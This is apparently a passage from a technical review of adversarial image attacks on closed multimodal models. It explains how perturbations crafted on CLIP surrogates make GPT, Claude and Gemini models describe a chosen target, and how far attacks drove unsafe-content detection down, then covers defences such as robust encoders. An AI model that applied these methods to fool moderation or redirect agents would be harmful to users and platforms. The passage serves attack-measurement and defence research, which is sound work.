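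On the larger sample, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell below 90% even at the lowest threshold. GPT-4.5 and o1 weren't part of this test. At a threshold of 0.5, where the descriptions should at least share a subject, M-Attack succeeded on about three in five images, which is still a strong result against a model whose encoder the attackers had never seen. Its relative lead over AnyAttack on GPT-4o grows as the threshold rises.

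At the same threshold of 0.5, AnyAttack succeeded in 4.6% to 8.2% of cases in these tests, compared with 0.6% in the 2026 re-test by Jia and colleagues. This supports the suspicion that the re-test's changes to AnyAttack weakened it.

### How much cropping adds

When Li and colleagues removed the cropping, most attacks failed. Cropping only the target didn't help, but cropping only the source worked almost as well as cropping both. Rotating or shifting the source, which also pushes part of it out of view, gave decent results, but changing its colours did not. The crops also have to be large. With regions covering 10% to 40% of the image, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

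The choice of surrogate encoders also affected the success rate, and the effect varied by victim model. Removing the encoder with 14-pixel patches lowered the success rate from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini. Removing the encoder with 32-pixel patches hardly changed the success rate on those two models but lowered it from 26% to 3% on Claude.

Cropping may help less than Li and colleagues' results suggest. As a baseline, they ran the 2023 image-matching attack, which compares whole images, using only the encoder with 14-pixel patches. It succeeded against GPT-4o on 2% of images. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.9% for the same attack, encoder, target model and threshold. If the higher figure is right, cropping and two more encoders together added only 17 percentage points on GPT-4o.

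However, their own paper also reports that only 7% of the descriptions from this baseline contained even one keyword, which is hard to reconcile with the higher success rate of 70%. The baseline's keyword results are identical to Li and colleagues' on all three models tested, so they probably come from the earlier paper and not from a new test. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The two papers agree closely on M-Attack itself, and both report 86.8% on GPT-4o.

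### FOA-Attack: pairing clusters of patches

FOA-Attack, by Jia and colleagues, keeps M-Attack's crops and surrogates and also matches patch tokens. Matching every token directly would be wasteful because many encode nearly identical bits of sky or grass, so the attack first uses k-means to group similar token vectors within each image. It begins with three groups per image and represents each group by its centre.

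The attack then has to decide which group in the altered image should come to resemble which group in the target. Suppose the altered image has one group for a dog's fur and one for grass, and the target has one for a road and one for a car. The cost of a pairing is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two centres:

| | Road | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If each group moved towards its nearest counterpart, fur and grass would both move towards the road and nothing would move towards the car, which is probably the object the attacker cares about.

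Optimal transport prevents this by giving each group an equal share of a fixed quantity, here one half, and finding the plan with the lowest total cost for moving everything from one side to the other so that each target group receives exactly its share. Pairing fur with road and grass with car gives a total of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6. Pairing fur with car and grass with road gives ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4, so the attack uses this plan and pulls the fur towards the car.

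With more groups, FOA-Attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to find an approximate plan. The algorithm starts from weights exp(−cost/λ), with λ = 0.1, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until every group has its share. In the example, it assigns 0.44 to each of the two chosen pairings and 0.06 to each of the others, for a total cost of 0.42. FOA-Attack multiplies the total cost by 0.2 and adds it to the loss on the summary vectors.

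Each group has equal weight regardless of how many patches it contains, so a small car counts as much as a large stretch of road. The drawback, according to the 2026 paper extending the attack, is that every group must be matched even if the other image contains nothing like it, which can push the perturbation in misleading directions.

FOA-Attack also adjusts how much weight it gives each of the three encoders during the attack. An encoder whose loss is falling quickly gets less weight, so the perturbation isn't optimized for only the encoder that is easiest to fool.

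The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs at the stricter threshold of 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 21.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% |

FOA-Attack did better than M-Attack on every model, whatever the threshold. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 94.8% of cases at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 86.8% for M-Attack, and in 11.2% at 0.9, compared with 4.7%. All the keywords appeared in 27% of GPT-4o's descriptions with FOA-Attack and 13% with M-Attack.

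It is less clear that optimal transport explains the improvement. When an attack with three groups fails, FOA-Attack tries again with five, while M-Attack makes only one attempt. In a smaller test with 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 73% with GPT-4o, FOA-Attack with three groups alone on 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second attempt on 81%. The second attempt nearly doubled the computing time, from 113 to 217 minutes. A fair comparison would give M-Attack a second attempt too. Removing the patch loss from the full method lowered its success from 81% to 76%, and removing the adjustable weights lowered it to 79%. With 100 images, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

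### M-Attack-V2: steadier gradients

M-Attack computes its gradient from one new crop at each step. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that gradients from consecutive steps had almost zero cosine similarity over the area the two crops shared, so the optimiser was pushing the same pixels in nearly unrelated directions. Even for two crops taken at the same step, the similarity fell below 0.1 once their overlap was less than 80% of their combined area.

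The main cause is that a vision transformer divides an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch. This alters every token, which changes the attention between tokens and the gradient at each pixel. The gradients also have sharp spikes, and a shift of a few pixels is enough to misalign the spikes in two gradients. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network without a patch grid, the gradients of overlapping crops remained similar.

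M-Attack also crops the target, which adds a different kind of instability. Each new target crop changes the embedding the attack is trying to reach, whereas a new source crop gives the encoder another view of the image being altered.

M-Attack-V2 makes four changes. The most important is to average the gradients of ten source crops at every step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the deviations of two crops, then the variance of an average over K crops is at most

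σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

Averaging the gradients from ten crops reduces the variance to about a tenth if the gradients are only weakly correlated. In the reported measurements, the similarity between consecutive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2. A simple model shows that this rise is plausible. If each gradient is a shared part plus independent noise, and any two have a cosine of c, then two averages over K crops have a cosine of Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c). With ten crops, a barely detectable c of 0.024 becomes about 0.2, because averaging reduces the noise that hid the shared direction.

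The second change is to use two similar photographs from COCO alongside the target image, found by comparing CLIP embeddings, and to apply only mild crops and rotations to all three. This gives the perturbation several examples of the subject to match without moving the target far at any step.

The third is a running average of past gradients, which Zhao and colleagues call patch momentum. A corner pixel that appears in few crops keeps moving in the direction of its last gradients. The update also divides each gradient by its recent size, which reduces the spikes. When a plain sign step replaced this update, success fell from 67% to 46% on Claude 3.7 but only from 99% to 98% on GPT-4o.

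The fourth change is a different set of surrogates, four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16, 32 and 32 pixels. Zhao and colleagues chose them after comparing pairs of encoders:

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
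| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |

These results suggest that much of Claude's apparent robustness in the earlier tests came from a mismatch with the surrogates. M-Attack and FOA-Attack each used three surrogates, only one of which had 32-pixel patches. When the improved attack used only two encoders, both with 32-pixel patches, it reached 70% on Claude 3.7. This could mean that Claude's encoder processes images in coarser units, but the experiment can't confirm it.

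The first version of the paper reports that, at the threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 raised success from 98% to 100% on GPT-5, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8% to 30% on Claude 4. It also succeeded on 98% of images with o3, a model that can examine an image as part of its reasoning. In some cases, o3 detected suspicious artefacts but still described the attacker's target. Only 23% of its descriptions contained all the keywords, so they usually left out some of the target's content.

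Averaging over crops still helped when Zhao and colleagues re-ran the attack on newer models. Removing the averaging lowered success by 11 to 14 points on two versions of GPT-6. Averaging requires more computation, since each step needs ten forward and backward passes through every surrogate instead of one.

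## Matching across layers and encoders, and tests on the commercial models of 2026

M-Attack-V2's success on Claude 3.7 depended heavily on the surrogates' patch size. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can easily pick the wrong surrogates. Most attacks relied on the last layer of three or four CLIP models, and researchers have since tried to make the choice of surrogates matter less by adding encoders or using more layers of each one.

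### How much each extra surrogate adds

An image optimised on two surrogates may fool only those two. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues (not the LLaVA group) compared this to training a model on too little data, with the surrogates as the data. If surrogates were independent random draws from the population of all models, the best image for T of them would approach the best image for the whole population at a rate of 1/√T. Real models often share training data, so the researchers treat this result as motivation rather than a prediction.

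For the experiment, they gathered 64 image classifiers and altered 100 photographs, with a budget of 8, so that the classifiers would see a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. On classifiers outside the set, success roughly followed

success rate = α log T + C

where α and C depend on the victim and C also depends on the target. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 therefore adds as many percentage points as going from one to two, but requires 32 times as many additional models. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%. With few surrogates, the results varied widely with the models picked.

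Averaging the surrogates' gradients stopped working as the set grew towards 30 models, because the gradients increasingly cancelled out and the average shrank to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues avoided this with the optimiser from the 2023 attack on Bard, which favours directions that help on every surrogate.

The images also worked on three open chat models, LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision, even though the surrogates were all ordinary classifiers. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, though the rate varied widely between victim models. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each description named the target object, and they counted an attack as a failure if GPT-4 found the image badly corrupted. With CLIP encoders as surrogates, they report success above 90% on GPT-4o and above 80% on several other commercial models. They recommend running larger experiments rather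 than designing more intricate algorithms for a handful of surrogates.

### MPCAttack, VCP-Attack and FRA-Attack

Most later attacks have used three to eight surrogates. MPCAttack, from early 2026, combines models trained in different ways. It adds DINOv2, which was trained only on images, and the small chat model InternVL3-1B to three CLIP encoders. The extra models can't explain all of its success. When Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack the same five surrogates, it succeeded in 34.8% of cases on six commercial models, compared with 58.9% for MPCAttack.

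VCP-Attack compares embeddings only along the directions where they vary most. It finds these directions from example pictures related to the target and others related to the source, then moves the altered image towards the target examples and away from the source examples. The main directions are much more similar across encoders than the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of directions, the overlap between pairs of its eight surrogates averaged 0.60 for the ten strongest directions and 0.12 for the ten weakest, compared with about 0.01 for random sets of ten.

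*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRA-Attack, which applies a cosine transform to the sequence of patch tokens. The slow components describe what many patches share, which the summary vector already covers. The fast components describe how patches differ from one another, and the attack matches the strongest of these. In the pixel gradient, however, it weakens the fast components, because the researchers expect them to be specific to the surrogate.

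With three CLIP surrogates, FRA-Attack succeeded on 76.8% of images against Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.5% against GPT-5.4. M-Attack-V2, run without its extra target photographs, reached 64.5% and 37.9%. With only one surrogate, FRA-Attack fell to 23% on Claude and 6% on GPT-5.4, so its better matching method could not make up for the loss of two encoders.

### O-Attack: a block of late layers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, questioned whether the last layer is the best place to compare images. They looked for similar layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let the rows of X be one layer's embeddings of a set of images, after subtracting their average, and let Y be the same for another layer. Then

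CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, each layer gets a table of how similar it considers every pair of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables. The two layers can have vectors of different lengths, and one of them can even process captions instead of images.

Nie and colleagues applied CKA to 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions, using the last five layers of two CLIP models, LLaVA-1.6, and InternVL-3.5. Some earlier pairs of image and text layers matched at least as well as the final pair. The closest match between the larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5 did not involve their final layers. The photographs were unaltered, and the researchers acknowledge that high CKA alone doesn't guarantee transfer.

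O-Attack appeared in September 2026 and uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack. It takes the summary token after each of the last 15 image layers of the largest encoder and the last four image layers of each smaller encoder, and passes all these tokens through CLIP's final projection. Unlike FOA-Attack, it doesn't match patch tokens.

A language model writes five captions for the source image and five for the target. For each encoder, crop and layer, the attack then computes two scores:

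image score = cos(altered image, target image)

text score = cos(altered image, target caption) − cos(altered image, source caption)

Subtracting the source caption's embedding may help with the modality gap. If all text embeddings share a common component, the subtraction removes it, so the score rewards only what distinguishes the target caption from the source caption and doesn't move the image's embedding towards the region where texts lie.

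After averaging over layers, three encoders and ten crops give 30 values of each score. The attack solves

minimise −mean(image) + λ₁ · var(image) + α [ −mean(text) + λ₂ · var(text) ]

where the constants λ₁, λ₂ and α set the weights of the terms. The variance terms penalise disagreement. For example, suppose that one altered image scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders and another scores 0.7 on all of them. Both average 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has none, so the attack prefers the second. If the victim's encoder happens to resemble the third surrogate, this choice raises the score there from 0.3 to 0.7.

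O-Attack also uses dropout, which randomly switches off a share of each surrogate's internal values at every step. The perturbation therefore has to work on many slightly different versions of each encoder. The maximum share rises during the attack, from 10% to 15% for the largest encoder and from 5% to 10% for the other two.

### Results on ten commercial models

Each test used 1,000 pairs of source and target images, a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.5.

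| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
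| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

O-Attack did best on every model, beating the next-best attack by about 31 points on GPT-5.4 but by less than two on GLM-4.6V. Nie and colleagues call all ten models "frontier", although the list includes lighter versions such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Step 3.7 Flash. Their appendix lists Grok 4.1 Fast instead of Grok 4.3, so it is unclear which version they tested.

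The results still depend heavily on the perturbation budget. On the first six models in the table, O-Attack's average fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16 to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. On Kimi K2.5, O-Attack's result fell from 79.7% to 25%. M-Attack's average on the six models fell from 39.7% to 12.2% when the budget was halved.

Removing the captions lowered O-Attack's average success rate on these six models from 81.4% to 64.2%, and removing dropout lowered it to 71.2%. The captions seem to help mainly in combination with the late image layers. In a simpler version that used only the last image layer and no dropout, adding captions raised the success rate from 59.8% to 60.7%. Adding the late image layers to that version raised it to 71.2%.

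The tests don't isolate the effect of penalising disagreement. The simplest version already scored about 20 points above M-Attack, but it also averaged over ten crops where M-Attack uses one. M-Attack-V2 had shown how much such averaging helps.

Some of these differences may also come from the choice of images. The reduced versions have whole-number success rates on every model, so they were probably tested on 100 image pairs each, while the full version's 81.4% comes from the 1,000-pair test. The comparison of dropout schedules seems to mix the two test sizes in the same way. In that comparison, small changes to the schedule seemed to lower the success rate by 6 to 9 points, nearly as much as removing dropout altogether.

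In Jia and colleagues' tests, M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and their own attack all scored about ten points higher on a 100-pair sample than on the full 1,000 pairs, so the smaller sample was probably easier. Nie and colleagues' smaller sample could also have been easier or harder than their full set, so the drop of 17 points without captions is better evidence than the drop of 10 without dropout.

O-Attack depends less than FRA-Attack on having several surrogates. It still averaged 60% on the six models with a single CLIP encoder, and adding a fourth encoder to the usual three raised its average by less than one point. The attack takes about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card.

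### IAU-FOA: leaving poor matches out

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published IAU-FOA, an extension of their FOA-Attack. FOA-Attack gave every group of patches an equal share of the pairing, even if the other image contained nothing like it.

Suppose the source image has a dog and some sky, and the target has a cat and a bookshelf. The cosine similarities between the groups are:

| | Cat | Bookshelf |
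|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 0.1 |

FOA-Attack would pair the dog mainly with the cat and the sky mainly with the bookshelf, and weight both pairings equally. Half of the weight in this part of the loss would then go to the sky, which has no good match.

IAU-FOA replaces the fixed shares with penalties for departing from them. For each group in the altered image, it finds the highest similarity to any target group, here 0.6 for the dog and 0.2 for the sky. It divides these values by their average, 0.4, to get 1.5 and 0.5, then multiplies the results by 0.2 to get penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The sky is therefore penalized less than the dog for the same departure from its share.

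The Sinkhorn algorithm raises each group's correction factor to the power ρ/(ρ + 0.1), where ρ is the group's penalty weight. An exponent below 1 makes only part of the correction needed to restore the group's full share. The exponents are 0.75 for the dog, 0.5 for the sky and 2/3 for both target groups. After the algorithm converges and the attack rescales the plan to a total of 1, the sky's share has fallen from 50% to about 16%, and the dog accounts for the rest.

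The attack also varies exposure and colour. At each step it makes five copies of the altered image, with brightness multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. It then multiplies each colour channel in each copy by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and averages the gradients from all five copies. These changes leave shapes in place, so the perturbation has to rely on features that persist under different lighting. Li and colleagues had tried colour changes in place of crops in M-Attack, but the changes did not help.

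On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, the full attack averaged 85.5%. Removing the exposure and colour changes lowered this to 67.5%, and removing patch matching lowered it to 69.2%. Returning to equal shares lowered it by only about four points, to 81.2%. In a comparison on three of the models, loosening the shares equally for all groups did no better than keeping them fixed, so any benefit seems to come from treating poorly matched groups differently.

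Much of the gain from the exposure and colour changes may come just from having several varied copies. Admix, an older method that blends other images into the copies, reached 81.8% with the same number of copies.

FOA-Attack gave less weight to a surrogate encoder on which the attack was improving quickly, while IAU-FOA gives it more. Jia and colleagues reported a benefit from both rules. Random weights (81.7%) also did slightly better than equal weights (80.0%), so varying the weights at all may matter more than which encoders the rule favors.

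### Tests on newer models in August 2026

IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on six commercial models in the main test, which used 1,000 pairs. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models, also with 1,000 pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
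| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer models were not consistently more resistant than their predecessors in the main test. IAU-FOA succeeded on 69.6% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and on a somewhat smaller share with the three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

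It's hard to tell whether IAU-FOA or O-Attack is stronger, because the two papers report different rates even for the older attacks. Each cell below gives the rate from Nie and colleagues' paper, then the rate from Jia and colleagues'.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | The paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% / 21.9% | 46.5% / 38.3% | 43.5% / 39.0% | 77.2% / 67.2% |
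| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% / 42.5% | 76.4% / 63.0% | 76.7% / 62.1% | 81.6% / 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% / 31.2% | 66.7% / 50.6% | 77.6% / 67.5% | 80.9% / 78.9% |

O-Attack's rates are 2 to 10 points higher than IAU-FOA's, but M-Attack-V2, which both papers tested, also scored 8 to 16 points higher in the O-Attack paper. Both groups drew their target images at random from the same collection, so they probably used different image pairs. Jia and colleagues also ran the older attacks with their own five surrogate models.

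### Newer victims or a stricter criterion

M-Attack's own paper reported a 95% success rate on GPT-4o, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4. About half of this drop also appears on GPT-4o, where M-Attack's rate fell to 61.4% in Li and colleagues' larger test, which used a stricter threshold of 0.5. The other 32 points are the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 at the same threshold, though some of them may come from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

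Not all of the other developers' models became harder to fool. The next table compares M-Attack's results at a threshold of 0.5 in the 2025 papers and the two 2026 re-runs.

| Developer | Tests in 2025 | Tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60–61% on GPT-4o | 22–29% on GPT-5.4 |
| Google | 44–45% on Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31–38% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Anthropic | 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

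Yuan and colleagues also measured a 42% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, about seven times the rate for the same attack on the older Claude model. Anthropic doesn't disclose its encoders, but a switch to an encoder more similar to the CLIP surrogates would explain the rise. A low success rate on one version of a model therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on the next.

VCP-Attack's tests used a looser criterion. A language model judged whether the victim's description was closer to the source or the target, given a label for each, such as "zebra" and "cockatoo". It judged each description twice, with the labels in reverse order the second time, and the attack succeeded if it chose the target both times. A description of something else could still count as a success if it was slightly closer to the target.

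By this measure, M-Attack averaged 55.8% on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Using the 0.5 threshold, Yuan and colleagues measured its success rate at 24.0% on GPT-5.2 and 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. Even perfect success on Claude would bring the average to only 50.3%, so the choice of models can't explain the 55.8%. The most likely reason for the higher figure is that the judge was asked an easier question. VCP-Attack's average of 75.3% on these models isn't comparable with O-Attack's 77.1%.

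### VISTA and the lower threshold

VISTA, also from October 2026, uses a chat model's answers to decide where to place the perturbation (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*). It covers parts of the source image with grey squares and records how the answers change. With three prompts for each of 40 masks and one query on the full image, this takes 121 queries. VISTA then gives more of the perturbation budget to the regions that affect the answers most. Grounding-Driven Attack concentrated its changes in a similar way, but VISTA keeps the change at every pixel within the stated limit of 16.

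The attack can send its queries to the victim itself or to an open model such as Qwen3-VL. When it queried the victim, with eight surrogates and a threshold of 0.3, it succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it queried Qwen3-VL instead, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the rates for querying the victim to 69%, 59% and 31%.

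Human judgments give some support to the lower threshold. Three people judged 300 of the victims' answers without seeing the scores and found that 77.7% matched the intended target, compared with 79.3% under the 0.3 rule. The judges and the rule agreed on 93.7% of the answers. But a person can accept a description that gets the subject right and misses most of the details. On GPT-5, only 19% of the descriptions in the Qwen3-VL version contained all three target keywords.

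The claim that VISTA works much better than older attacks on Claude is less well supported. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while three other groups measured 42% to 43%. Those groups used a stricter threshold, so the threshold can't explain their higher results. The 9% is close to the 8% that the M-Attack-V2 paper reported for M-Attack on the older Claude 4. VISTA's 31%, at a threshold of 0.5, is lower than what the other groups measured for M-Attack.

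The researchers also uploaded 100 altered images to the three chatbots' ordinary web pages and report 92% success. They selected the images but don't explain how, so the figure doesn't show how often the attack would work with an arbitrary image.

### More reasoning does not reliably help

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More effort did not consistently make the models more resistant. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% at high effort. If this test also used about 100 images, a six-point difference is too small to conclude that reasoning made the model more vulnerable.

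Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,000 pairs per model. Turning on reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Like Li and colleagues, they suggest that the attack takes effect before reasoning begins.

VISTA's results contain one sign that reasoning may help against the attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking lowered the success rate only from 64% to 60%, but the descriptions' average similarity to the target fell from 0.50 to 0.27. The success rate barely reflects this drop because any description that passes the low threshold of 0.3 counts as a success.

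### Descriptions, answers and decisions

Most of these success rates come from tests that asked the model for a short description. Jia and colleagues, for instance, limited it to 25 words. A short description names the main subject and omits most other details, so the attack has few chances to fail on details.

Nie and colleagues' examples show how much of the source image can remain. In one, the source shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Other models called the same image surreal or digitally manipulated. A user who asked about the vehicle might still have got an answer based on the original photograph.

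O-Attack also reduced accuracy on questions about 300 source photographs, from an average of 60.7% to 16.1% across six models. This drop includes every wrong answer, not just answers the attacker wanted, and making a model answer wrongly is easier than making it give a particular answer. In the same test, M-Attack lowered accuracy to 29.3%, although it had made the models describe the target in only 39.7% of cases.

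Nie and colleagues tested content moderation, which is closer to a decision with consequences than describing an image is. They altered unsafe pictures and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether the pictures contained a given kind of unsafe content. Across four categories, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. This attack succeeds if the model mistakes the picture for any harmless scene. Making a web agent buy a particular product or send a particular message requires a far more specific error, and success at changing a description doesn't measure whether an attacker can cause one.

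## Defences since 2024: robust encoders, filters and detectors

Embedding matching works because a change too small to notice can move an image's embedding a long way. A defender can retrain the encoder so that its embeddings move less, or leave the model unchanged and clean or screen its input images. Almost any defence can look good against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive attack, designed to get around the specific defence, is a harder test.

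### FARE: an attack turned into a training rule

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, built a defence called FARE from the untargeted form of the attack. It starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder, a frozen original φ₀ and a copy φ that training can change. For each training image x, projected gradient descent looks for the altered image z that moves the embedding furthest. Training then adjusts φ to pull that embedding back to where the original encoder puts the clean image. The loss for one image is

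L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The search takes ten steps. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the ImageNet photographs, without labels or captions. Two passes through the photographs were enough, and they took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The researchers trained two versions, FARE-2 with a budget of 2 and FARE-4 with a budget of 4.

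The unaltered image is one of the candidates for z, so the loss is at least ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖². A low loss therefore means that the new encoder's output is also close to the old one's on clean images. The connectors and language models of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo learned to use φ₀, and they receive roughly the same vectors from φ, so a defender can swap the encoders without retraining anything else.

An earlier method, TeCoA, lacks this property. It trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly by comparing their embeddings with those of the class names. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so training can change the lengths even though the connectors depend on them. On clean images, the average squared distance from CLIP's original embedding was 293 for TeCoA trained with a budget of 4 and 48 for FARE-4.

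FARE should also hinder targeted attacks. If an attacker can move an image's embedding at most r from φ₀(x), and the target's embedding is at distance D from φ₀(x), then by the triangle inequality the attacker can get no closer to the target than D − r. With a budget of 4, the average squared distance under attack was 904 for the original CLIP and 82 for FARE-4, so r is roughly 30 for CLIP and 9 for FARE-4. These distances came from a 100-step attack, and a better attack might find larger ones.

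The loss covers only the summary vector, so it does not guarantee that the patch tokens LLaVA uses also become more stable. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including all the tokens in the loss took more memory and computation but did not improve the results.

### Forcing an exact sentence

In their main targeted test, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 end to end instead of using embedding matching. The attack went through whichever encoder was in place, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. They tried six target texts, including a link, a false claim about vaccines and a command to send an email, on 25 images each. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps and succeeded only if the output contained the exact target text.

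With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded on all 150 images at budgets of both 2 and 4. With the robust encoders, it never succeeded at a budget of 2. At 4, it succeeded on three images with FARE-2 and on none with FARE-4. Zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

At a budget of 2, a 500-step attack broke the undefended model in only 59% of cases, so testing with so few steps would have made even the original CLIP look partly robust.

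An attacker who only wants to spoil the answer has a much easier task. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) on clean images and under an untargeted end-to-end attack with a budget of 4. Caption results are CIDEr scores, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
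|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

FARE-4 prevented the attacker from making the model output a chosen sentence, but the caption score still fell by 60% under attack. Even without an attack, using the encoder lowered LLaVA's caption score by 11% and its accuracy on questions about writing in photographs by a quarter. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there, its F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3. When the encoder was used as a classifier, its accuracy fell most on satellite pictures, from 62.6% to 18.3%. ImageNet contains mostly ordinary photographs, which may be why training on it preserved so little of this ability.

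To test larger perturbation budgets, Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' 2023 jailbreak attack separately against each version of LLaVA, then asked each version 40 harmful questions.

| Budget | Harmful answers with CLIP | Harmful answers with FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 24 | 15 |
| 32 | 28 | 16 |
| 64 | 36 | 23 |

FARE-4 kept the number of harmful answers close to its starting level even at a budget of 32, eight times its training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness. A later test supports their warning, since an attack with a budget of 8 reduced LLaVA's caption score with FARE-4 to 18. Spoiling a caption is easier than producing a harmful answer, but after such a drop at 8, a determined attacker could probably produce more harmful answers at 32 than the preliminary test found.

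### Sim-CLIP and the strength of the test attack

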